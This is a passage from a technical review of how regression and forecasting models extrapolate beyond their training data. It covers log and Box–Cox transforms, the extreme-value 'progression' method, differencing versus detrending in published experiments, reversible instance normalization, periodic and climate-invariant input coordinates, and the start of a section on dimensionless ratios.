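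It is also unclear how blind these tests were. Yadav and colleagues say in their introduction that they adjusted the method against the exact solution outside the training range, but later they write that they used that solution only to measure errors.

### Small errors on the log scale multiply

When a model predicts the natural log of a target, an error of d in the log multiplies the final prediction by e^d. If the fitted exponent of a power law is 0.1 too high, the prediction is 26% too high after x has grown tenfold, since 10^0.1 is 1.26, and 58% too high after x has grown a hundredfold. The error grows much faster for exponentials. If the fitted rate is 0.1 too high, the prediction is 2.2 times the true value after 8 units of x and 5 times the true value after 16.

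Errors of roughly this size are normal in the running example. With 150 evenly spread points and noise of 0.2, the fitted exponent of x² has a standard deviation of about 0.053, and an error of that size shifts the prediction at x = 10 by roughly 10%. For 4^(x−1), the fitted rate has a standard deviation of only about 0.036, but an error of that size makes the prediction at x = 10 too high or too low by a factor of about 1.36.

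Aguilar and colleagues measured an error of 12.8% for least squares on the exponential, compared with 3.2% on x². Both figures are averages of only three runs, and the first had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so more runs could easily give higher averages.

### The back-transform returns a median

If log y equals a straight line plus noise that is as likely to be positive as negative, exponentiating the fitted line estimates the median of y, while ordinary least squares on the original scale estimates the mean. Half of the logs lie above the true line, and exponentiating preserves their order, so half of the original values lie above the exponentiated line.

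The mean of y is higher than the value you get by averaging its logs and converting back, because exponentiating stretches large values more than small ones. For example, the base-10 logs of 10 and 1,000 average 2, which converts back to 100, but the numbers themselves average 505. If the noise on the natural-log scale is normal with standard deviation s, y has a lognormal distribution, and its mean is e^(s²/2) times its median. Predicting the mean instead of the median therefore raises the prediction by 13% for s = 0.5 and by 65% for s = 1.

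Duan's 1983 smearing estimate, which does not require normal noise, adds each training residual to the predicted log, back-transforms each sum and averages the results. This is the same as multiplying the back-transformed prediction by the average of e^r over the training residuals r. If the residuals were −1, 0 and 1, the factor would be 1.36.

Both corrections assume that the noise has the same spread on the log scale outside the training range as inside it. In the running example, that spread shrinks as x grows, because noise of 0.2 is 20% of the true value at x = 1, 5% at x = 2 and 0.2% at x = 10, where the right correction is almost zero. With noise this small the mistake hardly matters, but with stronger noise a correction estimated from the training data could make distant predictions worse.

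Some users don't need the correction, because the median is a sensible forecast for a single typical case. But someone who adds up many forecasts to get a total needs the mean, since the sum of the medians would usually be too low.

### The fit now weighs relative errors

Least squares on logs penalizes predicting 110 instead of 100 as much as predicting 1.1 instead of 1. On the original scale, the first error would count 10,000 times as much. Weighting the two errors equally makes sense if the noise is proportional to the target. Aguilar and colleagues note that least squares on logs gives the maximum-likelihood coefficients, the ones that make the data most probable, only if the noise multiplies the target and is lognormal.

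The noise in these data is additive, so after taking logs, the points near x = 1 are less precise than those near x = 2, but the fit weights them equally. The noise also biases the slope. At x = 1, noise of +0.2 and −0.2 gives logs of 0.182 and −0.223, which average −0.020 instead of 0. At x = 2, the average is too low by only 0.001. This lowers the left end of the fitted line more than the right end, so the fitted exponent is about 0.02 too high on average.

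A modeller can avoid this by fitting a·x^b to the untransformed targets. The growth order stays the same, but the loss again measures absolute errors. In the running example, this would remove most of the bias and reduce the standard deviation of the exponent from about 0.053 to 0.042.

### Zeros and negative values

Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the code Aguilar and colleagues used for the running example replaces any target below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸, whose natural log is −18.4. One such value among logs that mostly lie between 0 and 1.4 would ruin the fit, though at their noise level targets would almost never fall that low.

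A common alternative is log(1 + y), which is zero when y is zero. But it approximates log y only when y is large. For small y it is close to y itself, so it doesn't straighten a power law near the origin. For example, if y = x², a straight line fitted to log(1 + y) against log x at x = 1 and x = 2 predicts y = 41 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The result also depends on the units, because adding 1 changes a length in kilometres much more than the same length in metres.

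The inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh(y) = log(y + √(y² + 1)), and the signed log, sign(y) · log(1 + |y|), also accept negative values. Both are nearly linear around zero and logarithmic far from it in either direction. Dividing y by a constant first changes where this transition occurs. If most training targets lie in the linear part, a straight-line fit gives little information about growth in the logarithmic part.

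### The Box–Cox family

The log belongs to a family of power transforms that Box and Cox introduced in 1964:

z = (y^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not 0, and z = log y if λ is 0.

Subtracting 1 and dividing by λ makes the first formula approach log y as λ approaches 0. With λ = 1 the shape of the data does not change, and λ = 0.5 amounts to a square root. The back-transform is (1 + λz)^(1/λ). Buriticá and Engelke (2024) explain in *Progression* that the aim is to simplify the relationship until a model such as a straight line fits well. Modellers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which favours the value that makes the residuals look most like normal noise with a constant spread.

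If z is a straight line in x, then y grows like x^(1/λ), so choosing λ also chooses the growth order. Each curve in this table equals 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2:

| λ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| growth | linear | quadratic | like x⁴ | like x¹⁰ | exponential |
| y at x = 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| y at x = 10 | 28 | 100 | 500 | 4,886 | 262,144 |

Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the curve by at most 0.13 between x = 1 and x = 2, but multiplies the prediction at x = 10 by five.

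### Setting the scale from the tails

Buriticá and Engelke instead base their transform on how quickly extreme values become rare. Their method, progression, replaces each input and target with a measure of its rarity. If a fraction p of the data exceeds a value in the upper half, the transformed value is −log(2p). A value that 1 in 100 observations exceed becomes 3.9, and a value that 1 in 1,000 exceed becomes 6.2.

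If the target always rises with the input and there is no noise, each example's input and target have the same rank. They are therefore equally rare, so on the new scale the relationship is the line y = x, whatever the original curve. With noise, the method assumes that the median still approaches a straight line for large inputs, with a slope between −1 and 1. Buriticá and Engelke prove that this holds, at least closely enough for their purpose, for many combinations of curve, input distribution and noise.

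The method cannot estimate the rarity of values beyond the largest observation by counting, so it fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard formula for tails in extreme-value statistics, to the largest inputs and another to the largest targets (the top 10% in the simulations). To make a prediction, it estimates how rare the new input is, uses the line to find how rare the target should be, and converts that rarity into a target value.

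The two log transforms are special cases of matching inputs to targets of equal rarity. Suppose the fraction of targets above y falls as 1/y. If the fraction of inputs above x falls as 1/x², equal rarity means y = x², a power law. If it falls as e^(−x), equal rarity means y = e^x, an exponential. The shapes of the two tails, rather than the choice of log transform, therefore determine which relationship applies.

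This only works if the training inputs have an informative tail. The theory requires that the inputs and targets have no upper limit and that the noise does not have a much heavier tail than the signal. The guarantee does not apply to the running example, because its inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2. When the conditions hold, the relative error of the predicted median shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, even for inputs some way beyond the data. How far beyond the data depends on the tails, and for some heavy-tailed distributions there is no limit. The guarantee does not cover absolute errors, which can still be large when the target is large.

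### Joining the method to a forest

Progression can also keep a random forest's predictions from going flat. For each new input, Buriticá and Engelke use the forest's weights on the training examples to fit a line on the rarity scale instead of taking an average. Beyond the largest training input, the weights stop changing, so the line stays fixed and the predictions continue along it. When there are several input variables, they add up one curve per variable, fitting each in turn to the residuals left by the others.

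Tests of this version used a square root, a quadratic and a cubic function, with 1,000 noisy training points in each of 50 repetitions. The test inputs extended to four to five times the largest input in a typical training sample. The ordinary forest's predictions were flat beyond the training range, as expected. A local linear forest, which fits lines on the original scale, did much better but could not follow the quadratic or the cubic.

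Progression performed about as well as engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen that assumes noise is added to the input before the function is applied. Progression overestimated the quadratic, while engression seemed to underestimate the slope of the cubic. With five inputs and a target that was not a sum of functions of the individual inputs, both methods still beat the two forests, and engression did best when the average of one input shifted.

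Buriticá and Engelke chose input and noise distributions that suit their theory, so these simulations don't show how well the method works when the tails are misleading. *Extrapolation of extreme covariates in generalized additive regression using extreme-value theory* (Carcaiso, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) applies extreme-value theory to another class of models, which add up one curve per input. In a May talk, *AI Weather Forecasting*, Engelke (2026) reported that AI weather models did not outperform physical ones on record-breaking events, then presented progression as a way to improve extrapolation in AI methods.

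## Detrending and differencing

A log transform can straighten a growth curve, but the model must still extend the line beyond its training data, which ordinary trees and tanh networks cannot do. Detrending and differencing remove the growth before training and add it back after prediction. Detrending subtracts a fitted trend, such as a straight line, and the model predicts the deviations from it. Differencing replaces each value in a series with its change from the previous value, so the model predicts changes instead of levels.

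### What differencing does to different kinds of growth

| Time t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| squares, t² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| after one difference | – | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| after two differences | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| doubling series, 2ᵗ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| after one difference | – | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| after two differences | – | – | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
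| log₂ of the doubling series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| after one difference | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear series becomes constant after one difference, the squares become constant after two, and a polynomial of degree d becomes constant after d differences. Differencing never makes the doubling series constant, because its differences also double. Its logarithm rises by the same amount at each step, so differencing the logarithm once gives a constant series.

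A decision tree trained on the changes in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts a change of 2 every time, which gives forecasts of 10, 12 and 14. The tree still cannot predict a change larger than those it was trained on, so differencing once is not enough if growth accelerates. In the squares up to 25, for example, the largest change is 9, so a single tree cannot predict the next changes of 11 and 13.

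### Returning to the original scale

To undo one difference, we add the predicted changes to the last known value. If T is the time of that value and d̂ stands for a predicted change, the forecast h steps ahead is

ŷ(T+h) = y(T) + d̂(T+1) + … + d̂(T+h).

If we difference a series twice, we have to sum twice to recover the original quantity. If the known squares end with 16 and 25, the last change is 9. The model predicts a second difference of 2 at each step, so the next two changes are 11 and 13. Adding these to 25 one after the other gives 36 and 49.

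For differences of logs, the sum becomes a product. Wideł (2026), in *Gradient Boosting on Trees for Time Series Forecasting*, gives the formula

ŷ(T+h) = y(T) · exp(ĝ(T+1) + … + ĝ(T+h)),

where ĝ is a predicted change in the natural log. If the doubling series ends at 32 and each ĝ is 0.693, the next forecasts are 64 and 128.

Seasonal differencing subtracts the value one full cycle earlier, such as the same week last year. The forecaster undoes it by adding the predicted change to that earlier value, or to an earlier forecast if the horizon is longer than a cycle. Seasonal differencing also removes a linear trend, because a trend of 0.5 a week adds the same 26 to every 52-week difference, whatever the season.

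### How forecast errors accumulate

Adding up predicted changes also adds up their errors. Suppose each predicted change has an independent error with variance σ². A forecast h steps ahead sums h of these errors, so its error has variance hσ².

With two differences, an error in the first predicted value raises or lowers every later change, and therefore counts h times in the level at step h. The error after it counts h − 1 times, and so on down to 1. The variance is

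σ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ² · h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6,

or roughly σ²h³/3 when h is large. Laglil, Hlal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Difference*, derive a recurrence that gives these weights for any differencing scheme. For three differences they are 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of σ:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
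| one difference | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| two differences | 1 | 7.4 | 19.6 | 74.3 |
| three differences | 1 | 19.3 | 89.1 | 770 |

Errors accumulate faster when they all have the same sign. If every predicted difference is too high by b, the forecast ten steps ahead is too high by 10b if the series was differenced once and by 55b if it was differenced twice.

An extra difference can still help if it makes the series much easier to predict. *Differencing the Diffusion Trajectory toward Uncertain Components for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three orders of differencing inside a diffusion model, a network that generates forecasts by gradually removing noise. Across seven benchmarks and four horizons, second-order differencing most often performed best. Third-order differencing did badly at long horizons when the future was not a smooth continuation of the past.

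### Fixed trends and random-walk trends

Two series can rise at the same average rate and still need different treatment. In a series with a fixed trend,

y(t) = a + bt + u(t),

the deviations u(t) are stationary. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary. In a series with a random-walk trend,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + b + e(t),

e(t) is an independent shock with a mean of zero. This kind of series is difference-stationary. Adding up its steps gives y(t) = y(0) + bt + e(1) + … + e(t), so every shock stays in the level permanently.

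Suppose a quantity starts at 100, rises by 1 a year on average, and reaches 115 in year 10 instead of the expected 110. If the trend is fixed, the extra 5 should fade, and the best forecast for year 20 is about 120. If the trend is a random walk, the extra 5 remains, and the best forecast is 125. The variance of the forecast error levels off for a fixed trend but grows in proportion to the horizon for a random walk.

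Differencing a series with a fixed trend, known as over-differencing, leaves b + u(t) − u(t − 1), so each deviation enters two neighbouring changes with opposite signs. If the deviations are independent, the changes have twice the variance of the deviations, and neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5. A forecaster who adds b at each step also carries the last deviation, u(T), into every forecast. This makes the error variance twice what it needs to be and the typical error 41% larger, but the error does not grow with the horizon.

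Detrending a random walk can do more damage, because the series often ends far from the fitted line. After 200 steps, the gap between the last value and a least-squares line has a standard deviation √(2 × 200/15) ≈ 5.2 times that of a single shock. A forecast on the line misses the next value by about that much, whereas adding b to the last value misses by only one shock. A model that predicts deviations from the line using their own recent values can avoid much of this error by learning that they fade slowly.

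Statistical tests often cannot tell the two kinds of trend apart. Suppose a fraction ρ of each deviation survives to the next step. A random walk has ρ = 1, which statisticians call a unit root, and any positive value below 1 means deviations fade. At ρ = 0.99, half of a deviation remains after 69 steps. With 200 observations, the standard error of an estimate of ρ is about 0.01 by the usual approximation, as large as the difference between 0.99 and 1. The tests are even weaker when the slope of the trend must also be estimated.

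### Qi and Zhang's experiment

Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, tested which treatment works best for a network when the kind of trend is uncertain. They simulated eight processes, with some parameters set to match the logarithm of US gross national product (GNP). Three had fixed trends (linear, nonlinear or broken at one point), three had random-walk trends of the same shapes, and two were nearly random walks (ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.97).

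They generated 100 series of 250 values for each process. The first 200 values were for training, the next 25 for choosing a network, and the last 25 for testing. Each series went through four treatments:

- The network predicted the series from its own past values.
- The network received only the time index, t.
- Qi and Zhang subtracted a fitted straight line and the network predicted the deviations from their past values.
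- The network predicted changes from past changes.

The networks were small, with one hidden layer of one to five S-shaped units. Those that used past values took one to five of them as inputs, which gave 25 candidate networks per series. Qi and Zhang converted all forecasts back to the original scale and compared their root-mean-square and mean absolute errors. The treatments ranked the same on both measures.

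| Process | Best treatment | How clear the win was |
|---|---|---|
| linear fixed trend | detrending | significant against all others |
| nonlinear fixed trend | differencing | significant against all others |
| broken fixed trend | detrending | not significant against differencing |
| three random-walk trends | differencing | mostly not significant against detrending or raw values |
| two near-random walks | differencing | mostly not significant against detrending or raw values |

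Differencing did so well on the nonlinear fixed trend partly because the main alternative, subtracting a straight line, left the curve in the data. Differencing does not require knowing the trend's formula. On the two broken trends, networks using raw values had errors almost 20% larger than networks using detrended or differenced data.

The time index alone ranked last on six processes and third on the other two. Every test time lay beyond the training range, where S-shaped units level off. On a random walk, the date also contains no information about the shocks accumulated so far.

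Qi and Zhang then repeated the comparison on the log of quarterly real GNP from 1947 to 2001, again testing on the last 25 values. Differencing gave the most accurate forecasts, followed by raw values, the time index and detrending. Compared with raw values, differencing reduced the root-mean-square error by 22–25% and the mean absolute error by 10–21%, depending on how much of the test period they counted.

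They conclude that differencing is always the best approach for neural networks, whether or not a series has a unit root. "Always" is too strong, since detrending clearly outperformed differencing on the linear fixed trend. Differencing was a good default in their experiment because it was often best and the alternatives had larger failures. They acknowledge that one real series provides little confirmation and that other simulation settings might change the result.

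### Later tests with trees and classical models

Removing the trend matters more for trees, as expected from the ceiling on their predictions. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) forecasts 23,000 yearly series from the M4 competition six years ahead. In about 76% of them, the test values went outside the historical range. The scaled error in the table is the mean absolute error divided by the average size of a one-step change in the training data.

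| Treatment for a single tree | Mean scaled error | Median scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| differencing, where a test called for it | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| dividing by the recent mean | 4.56 | 3.30 |
| subtracting the recent mean | 3.39 | 2.47 |

Here the recent mean is the average of the five preceding values, and the tree received those values with the same mean subtracted or divided out. For a linear trend, the next value is always three steps' growth above that average, so the tree's target is again constant. Averaging also reduces noise. If the deviations from a fixed trend are independent, the difference between the next value and the recent mean has 1.2 times their variance, while an ordinary difference has twice their variance. A random forest with this treatment reached a mean of 3.17, slightly better than 3.44 for exponential smoothing and 3.40 for ARIMA, a classical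 method that includes differencing.

Wideł advises always differencing or detrending the target when using boosted trees, a method Martínez and Frías did not test. In a small example, the tutorial *Dealing with Trends* adds an artificial upward trend to one shop's daily sales and trains boosted trees with the previous day's sales among the inputs. Predicting the change from the previous day gave a root-mean-square percentage error of 7.5%, compared with 11.6% for predicting sales directly.

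A broader experiment gives a less favourable picture of differencing. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, simulated 18 processes, with 13 series of 220 weekly values for each. They applied ten treatments and five models and forecast up to 24 weeks ahead. These are the average scaled errors over all models and horizons:

| Series | No treatment | Differencing | Linear detrending | Seasonal differencing |
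|---|---|---|---|---|
| stationary | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| fixed trend | 2.79 | 2.08 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| random walk | 2.46 | 2.51 | 2.31 | 3.75 |
| all 18 processes | 1.98 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.84 |

Differencing a series that was already stationary raised the error by 31%, not far from the 41% in the simple calculation above. Malla and Hu write that differencing also worsened forecasts of fixed trends, but their averages show an improvement from 2.79 to 2.08. Detrending did better still, which agrees with Qi and Zhang's result for linear trends.

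The random-walk row appears to contradict Qi and Zhang, but it covers only 26 simulated series and averages over five models that differ from theirs. Four were classical forecasting methods, most of which can already follow a trend, so differencing first could do little to improve their forecasts. The fifth was boosted trees, which can't follow a trend on their own, but the average doesn't show their result separately.

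Malla and Hu recommend choosing the treatment by its error on held-out data. In their simulations, this gave an average scaled error of 1.51, compared with 1.79 for a rule based on unit-root tests. The advantage is probably overstated because, by their description, the choice used errors from the shortest forecast horizon, which also counted towards the final score. They found the method less reliable on a single real series, where the wrong treatment can score best on one short test window. Differencing every time raised the average error on nine real series from 1.18 to 1.46.

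### Learned differencing in deep forecasters

Even a linear forecasting model can go wrong when it works on raw levels. If its forecast is a weighted sum of past values, raising the whole series by 100 raises the forecast by 100 only when the weights add up to 1. When they add up to 0.95, the forecast rises by 95 instead. *GatedLinear* (2026) uses this argument to justify a forecasting branch that works on changes, which stay the same when the level shifts.

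Laglil and colleagues suggest that deep forecasting models rarely use differencing because someone has to choose the order and the seasonal period by hand. Their method learns the choice instead. It subtracts a weighted sum of past values,

z(t) = x(t) − δ₁·x(t − 1) − … − δ_P·x(t − P),

and trains a network to predict future values of z. Then it adds the weighted sums back one step at a time. Setting δ₁ = 1 and the other weights to 0 gives ordinary differencing, and δ₁ = 2 with δ₂ = −1 gives two differences.

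They added this step to eight forecasting models and tested each on eight data sets. The mean squared error fell in 56 of the 64 cases, by up to 25.9%, and never rose by more than 3.5%. On an artificial linear trend with noise, the method learned 200 nearly equal weights. This amounts to subtracting the recent average, as Martínez and Frías did for trees.

The weights are also hard to learn because errors accumulate, so Laglil and colleagues trained the network on z first and only later on the reconstructed forecasts. Doing so reduced the squared error by 7.7% on average, compared with training on the reconstructed forecasts from the start. They prove that errors stay bounded at any horizon if the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1, but then the influence of the last known level also fades. With a single weight of 0.9 and predicted z values of zero, the forecasts for a series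 that stands at 100 fall to 90, 81 and 72.9.

The data sets cover electricity, weather, traffic and solar power, which all have strong daily cycles. The results therefore support learned differencing for forecasting in general, but provide little evidence about series that keep growing beyond their training range.

### Detrending when the input is not time

The same idea works for inputs such as size or distance. A simple model supplies the long-range behaviour, and a flexible model learns what is left over. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) first fits a Lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The modeller can include squares, products or other known functions of the inputs in this regression. A random forest then learns the residuals, and the final prediction is the sum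 of the two models' predictions.

Once an input is outside its training range, moving it further out doesn't change the forest's contribution, so any further growth in the prediction comes from the regression. Suppose we subtract the least-squares line, 3x − 13/6, from noise-free values of x² between 1 and 2, and train a fully grown tree on the residuals. Beyond 2, the tree adds a constant 1/6. The out-of-range error up to x = 10 is 61.3%, compared with about 90% for a tree alone and 61.7% for the line alone. If the regression includes an x² term and estimates its coefficient correctly, the error disappears.

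Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated functions, the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, and corn yields in Iowa counties. It was more accurate than an ordinary forest both inside and outside the training range, with much larger gains outside. In one test on the concrete data, they trained on samples with a cement-to-water ratio below 2 and predicted the strength of the rest. Corn yields have risen over the years, and an ordinary forest's error for 2015 was slightly more than 10% higher than plain linear regression's.

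Zhang and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validating the combined model, which may be a weakness because this rewards accuracy inside the training range. Within that range, the forest can make up for a slope that the penalty has shrunk too far, but it can't do so outside the range. In the concrete tests, the average penalty was 1.0 for the combined model and 0.08 for Lasso alone.

### Networks with fixed asymptotes

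In finance, theory often determines what happens at the extremes. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike. The option is worth almost nothing when the share price is very low, and about the share price minus the strike (ignoring interest) when it is very high. Plotted against the share price, these two values are straight lines, which are the asymptotes of the pricing function.

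Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg (2020), in *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*, build known asymptotic behavior into a network that replaces slow pricing calculations. They start with a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that has the correct asymptotes. A network then learns the difference between the true price and the spline. Subtracting the spline is not enough by itself, because an ordinary network's correction could keep growing outside the training range, so they add a layer that forces the correction to zero there.

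Antonov explains in *How can our knowledge of asymptotics translate into control* that banks need this control for stress tests, which use market conditions far from current ones. Training on a wider range instead requires more examples and can worsen the fit for ordinary conditions, and nobody knows in advance how wide the range must be. According to *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, the three researchers demonstrated the method on SABR, a common model of option prices, because they could compute its true values for any inputs.

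Routray and Hientzsch (2024), in *Enforcing Asymptotic Behavior with DNNs for Approximation and Regression in Finance*, propose a simpler version with one input. Between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the prediction is

A(x) + N(x) · c(x − L)²(x − U)²,

where A is the curve with the correct asymptotes, N is an ordinary network and c is a constant. Outside the limits, the prediction is A(x) alone. The squared factors bring both the correction and its slope to zero at L and U, so the pieces join smoothly.

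One of their examples is an option with a strike of 10, one year to expiry, 10% volatility and no interest. They set L to 7 and U to 13. At a share price of 13, the straight line gives 3 and the true price is about 3.0015, so switching to the line there introduces an error of only about 0.0015.

Fixing the asymptotes made training faster and more accurate. But in their first example, Routray and Hientzsch used training data from −10 to 10 and limits of −5 and 5, so they had data on part of both asymptotes and could estimate the straight lines from them. That test therefore measures how well the method fits the regions the data cover. Beyond the data, accuracy depends on whether the asymptotes are right.

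### Reversible instance normalization

Many forecasting networks remove the level of a series in another way. Reversible instance normalization, or RevIN, rescales each stretch of past values separately. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) sets out the procedure in four steps: compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the past values, standardize them, make a forecast, and convert it back. In symbols,

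forecast = μ + σ · f((x − μ)/σ).

The values 100, 110 and 120 have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10, so standardizing them gives −1, 0 and 1. If the network has learned to continue this pattern with 2, the forecast is 130. The values 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 also become −1, 0 and 1, so the same network forecasts 1,300, even if its training data contained no number above 200.

Normalization also works for a doubling series: 1, 2, 4 and 8, 16, 32 both become −0.87, −0.22 and 1.09, because they differ only in scale. Squares change shape, but they gradually approach the pattern of a straight line. The network must still learn the right continuation for each pattern. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that RevIN and several of its successors only shift and rescale the data, so they cannot reshape a skewed distribution as a log transform can.

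In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) compared RevIN with ordinary standardization, which uses one mean and one standard deviation for all the training data. They tested a transformer-based forecaster on later dates and on users or sensors absent from training. For electricity use, RevIN reduced the mean squared error from more than 21 to less than 1 at every horizon when they computed the training loss on the normalized scale. For road traffic, it raised the error by 12–18%. The level and spread of the traffic data varied little between training and test, so RevIN had little to correct.

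The main objection is that the level and scale can help predict what comes next. Suppose a road can carry at most 125 cars a minute. Counts of 20, 30 and 40 may well be followed by 50, but counts of 100, 110 and 120 cannot be followed by 130. After normalization, the two histories are identical, so the network has to continue them the same way. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar signal that reaches a limit. Differencing has the same drawback, since it reduces both histories to changes of 10 and 10.

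Researchers call this loss of information over-stationarization. *TimeSieve* (2024) describes one response, the Non-stationary Transformer, which normalizes the series but uses its original level and scale to adjust how strongly the network weighs different past values. Berthelier and colleagues agree that forecasting models probably need these statistics, but they know of no simple way to supply them to every kind of network. Supplying the level also brings back part of the original problem, because the level of a growing series eventually leaves the training range.

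## Coordinates in which new inputs fall back inside the range

Some transforms map new inputs into the range of the transformed training data. The model then interpolates on the transformed scale, even if the original inputs lie far outside the training range. Logarithms don't do this, because they bring distant inputs closer but still grow without limit.

### Sine and cosine coordinates

If a target repeats every 2π, a model can take sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. These two numbers locate a point on a circle, which repeats each time x increases by 2π. Training data from one full cycle therefore cover every possible input.

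Aguilar and colleagues trained their tanh network on noiseless values of sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The in-range error was 0.3% whether the network received x or the two coordinates. The out-of-range error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with the coordinates.

That test is easy, since one of the inputs is already the answer. But the same two inputs suit any sine wave with this period, because

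A·sin(x + c) = (A cos c)·sin x + (A sin c)·cos x.

Least squares only has to find the two coefficients in brackets, and two noiseless examples are enough unless their inputs differ by a multiple of π.

Other periodic shapes need a more flexible model. For the target sin x · cos 2x, Aguilar and colleagues supplied sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x as inputs. The target equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2, and no weighted sum of the four inputs produces sin 3x. Least squares had an out-of-range error of about 82%, compared with 2.5% for the network. On log scales, least squares did better than the network because the model had to continue a straight line beyond its data. On a circle, new inputs fall back inside the training range, so even an ordinary decision tree could handle them. Unlike a logarithm, a sine changes the order of the inputs and therefore the splits available to the tree.

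The modeller has to know the period, because training doesn't reliably find it. Aguilar and colleagues gave three types of sequence model a list of labels that repeated every 64 to 512 positions. When the inputs included a sine and cosine with the exact period, the models mislabelled at most 0.2% of positions beyond the training length. When the models had to learn the frequencies, the average error ranged from 5.5% to 99.6%, depending on the model, the period and the number of frequencies. With four learnable frequencies, every model still fitted the training range perfectly.

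### Climate-invariant inputs

Clocks and calendars supply many periods in advance. For other problems, physics can suggest a suitable transform.

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that can be about 100 km wide, too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. Researchers have trained neural networks on finer simulations to fill in the missing effects. Each network takes the temperature and humidity at each height in a column of air, and the conditions at the surface. It predicts how quickly clouds, turbulence and radiation heat and moisten each layer. To be useful for climate projections, it has to work in a warmer climate than the one in its training data.

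Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, tested this on a simulated planet covered by ocean. They trained networks on a climate 4 °C colder than a reference climate similar to today's, then tested them on one 4 °C warmer than the reference. Surface temperatures in the warmer climate's tropics were higher than any in the training data. Three of the inputs shifted noticeably with warming, and the researchers replaced all three.

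Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Its upper limit rises almost exponentially with temperature. For example, the pressure of water vapour in saturated air is about 32 hPa at 25 °C and about 50 hPa at 33 °C. Beucler and colleagues instead used relative humidity, which divides the actual vapour pressure by the pressure at saturation. This ratio stays mostly between 0 and 1 in every climate.

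**Temperature.** Subtracting the surface temperature from the temperature at each height would remove a uniform warming. But temperatures near the tropopause, the upper boundary of the weather layer, hardly change as the surface warms, so the subtraction would create a shift there. The replacement was the buoyancy of an imaginary parcel of air that rises from near the surface without mixing with its surroundings:

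buoyancy = g · (T_parcel − T) / T.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the temperature of the surrounding air. The parcel's temperature follows from conservation of energy, including the heat that condensing vapour releases. Positive buoyancy pushes the parcel upwards, which favours storms.

**Latent heat flux** is the energy that evaporation carries from the surface into the air. It depends on the wind and on the saturation deficit, which is how much more vapour the air near the surface could hold. Dividing the flux by this deficit (and by a constant) leaves a quantity that is roughly proportional to wind speed times air density and changes less with warming. The method works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same law.

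All versions of the network were about equally accurate in the cold climate. In the warm tropics, the squared error of the network with untransformed inputs was about ten times as high as in the cold tropics. Switching to relative humidity cut this error by a factor of 5 to 10. Adding buoyancy reduced the error for all four outputs, and adding the rescaled flux reduced it further for all but heating by sunlight. With all three replacements, the error was within about 25% of that of a network trained in the warm climate on untransformed inputs.

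The next table gives mean squared errors for the whole planet, in W²/m⁴, on data not used for fitting.

| Model | Training climate | Error in cold climate | Error in warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear regression, original inputs | cold | 288 | 759 |
| linear regression, new inputs | cold | 295 | 671 |
| network, original inputs | cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| network, new inputs | cold | 169 | 422 |
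| network, original inputs | warm | 386 | 362 |
| network, new inputs | warm | 199 | 355 |

With the original inputs, the cold-trained network did almost three times worse than linear regression in the warm climate, and further training in the cold climate made it even worse. Moving from warm to cold was easier, probably because the warm planet's humidity range includes most of the cold planet's.

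The new inputs address warming but not every other change. When Beucler and colleagues moved the cold-trained networks to a simulation with continents, the new inputs reduced the error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression on the original inputs had a lower error of 242. The network's error fell below that, to 224, only after the researchers added dropout and batch normalization, two standard training techniques.

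They chose among possible replacements by testing them in the reference climate, so the warm results are a fair test of the choice. A modeller with data from only one climate couldn't choose this way. They compared individual predictions with the simulations but didn't run the networks inside a climate model, where errors could build up over time.

### Dimensionless ratios

An input transform that maps new inputs to values seen in training cannot produce growth by itself. If x = 1 and x = 100 receive the same coordinates, the model must return the same number for both. If the target grows, that growth must come from the back-transform applied to the model's output, and dimensionless ratios provide a systematic way to do this.

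Suppose we measure the drag on smooth balls in water, with diameters of 0.5 to 2 cm and speeds of 0.5 to 2 m/s. We want the drag on a ball one metre across that moves at 2 m/s through oil. The force F depends on the speed v, the diameter d, and the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ. These five quantities involve three basic units: mass, length and time. By Buckingham's theorem, a standard result of dimensional analysis, the relationship reduces to one between 5 − 3 = 2 dimensionless numbers. We can choose

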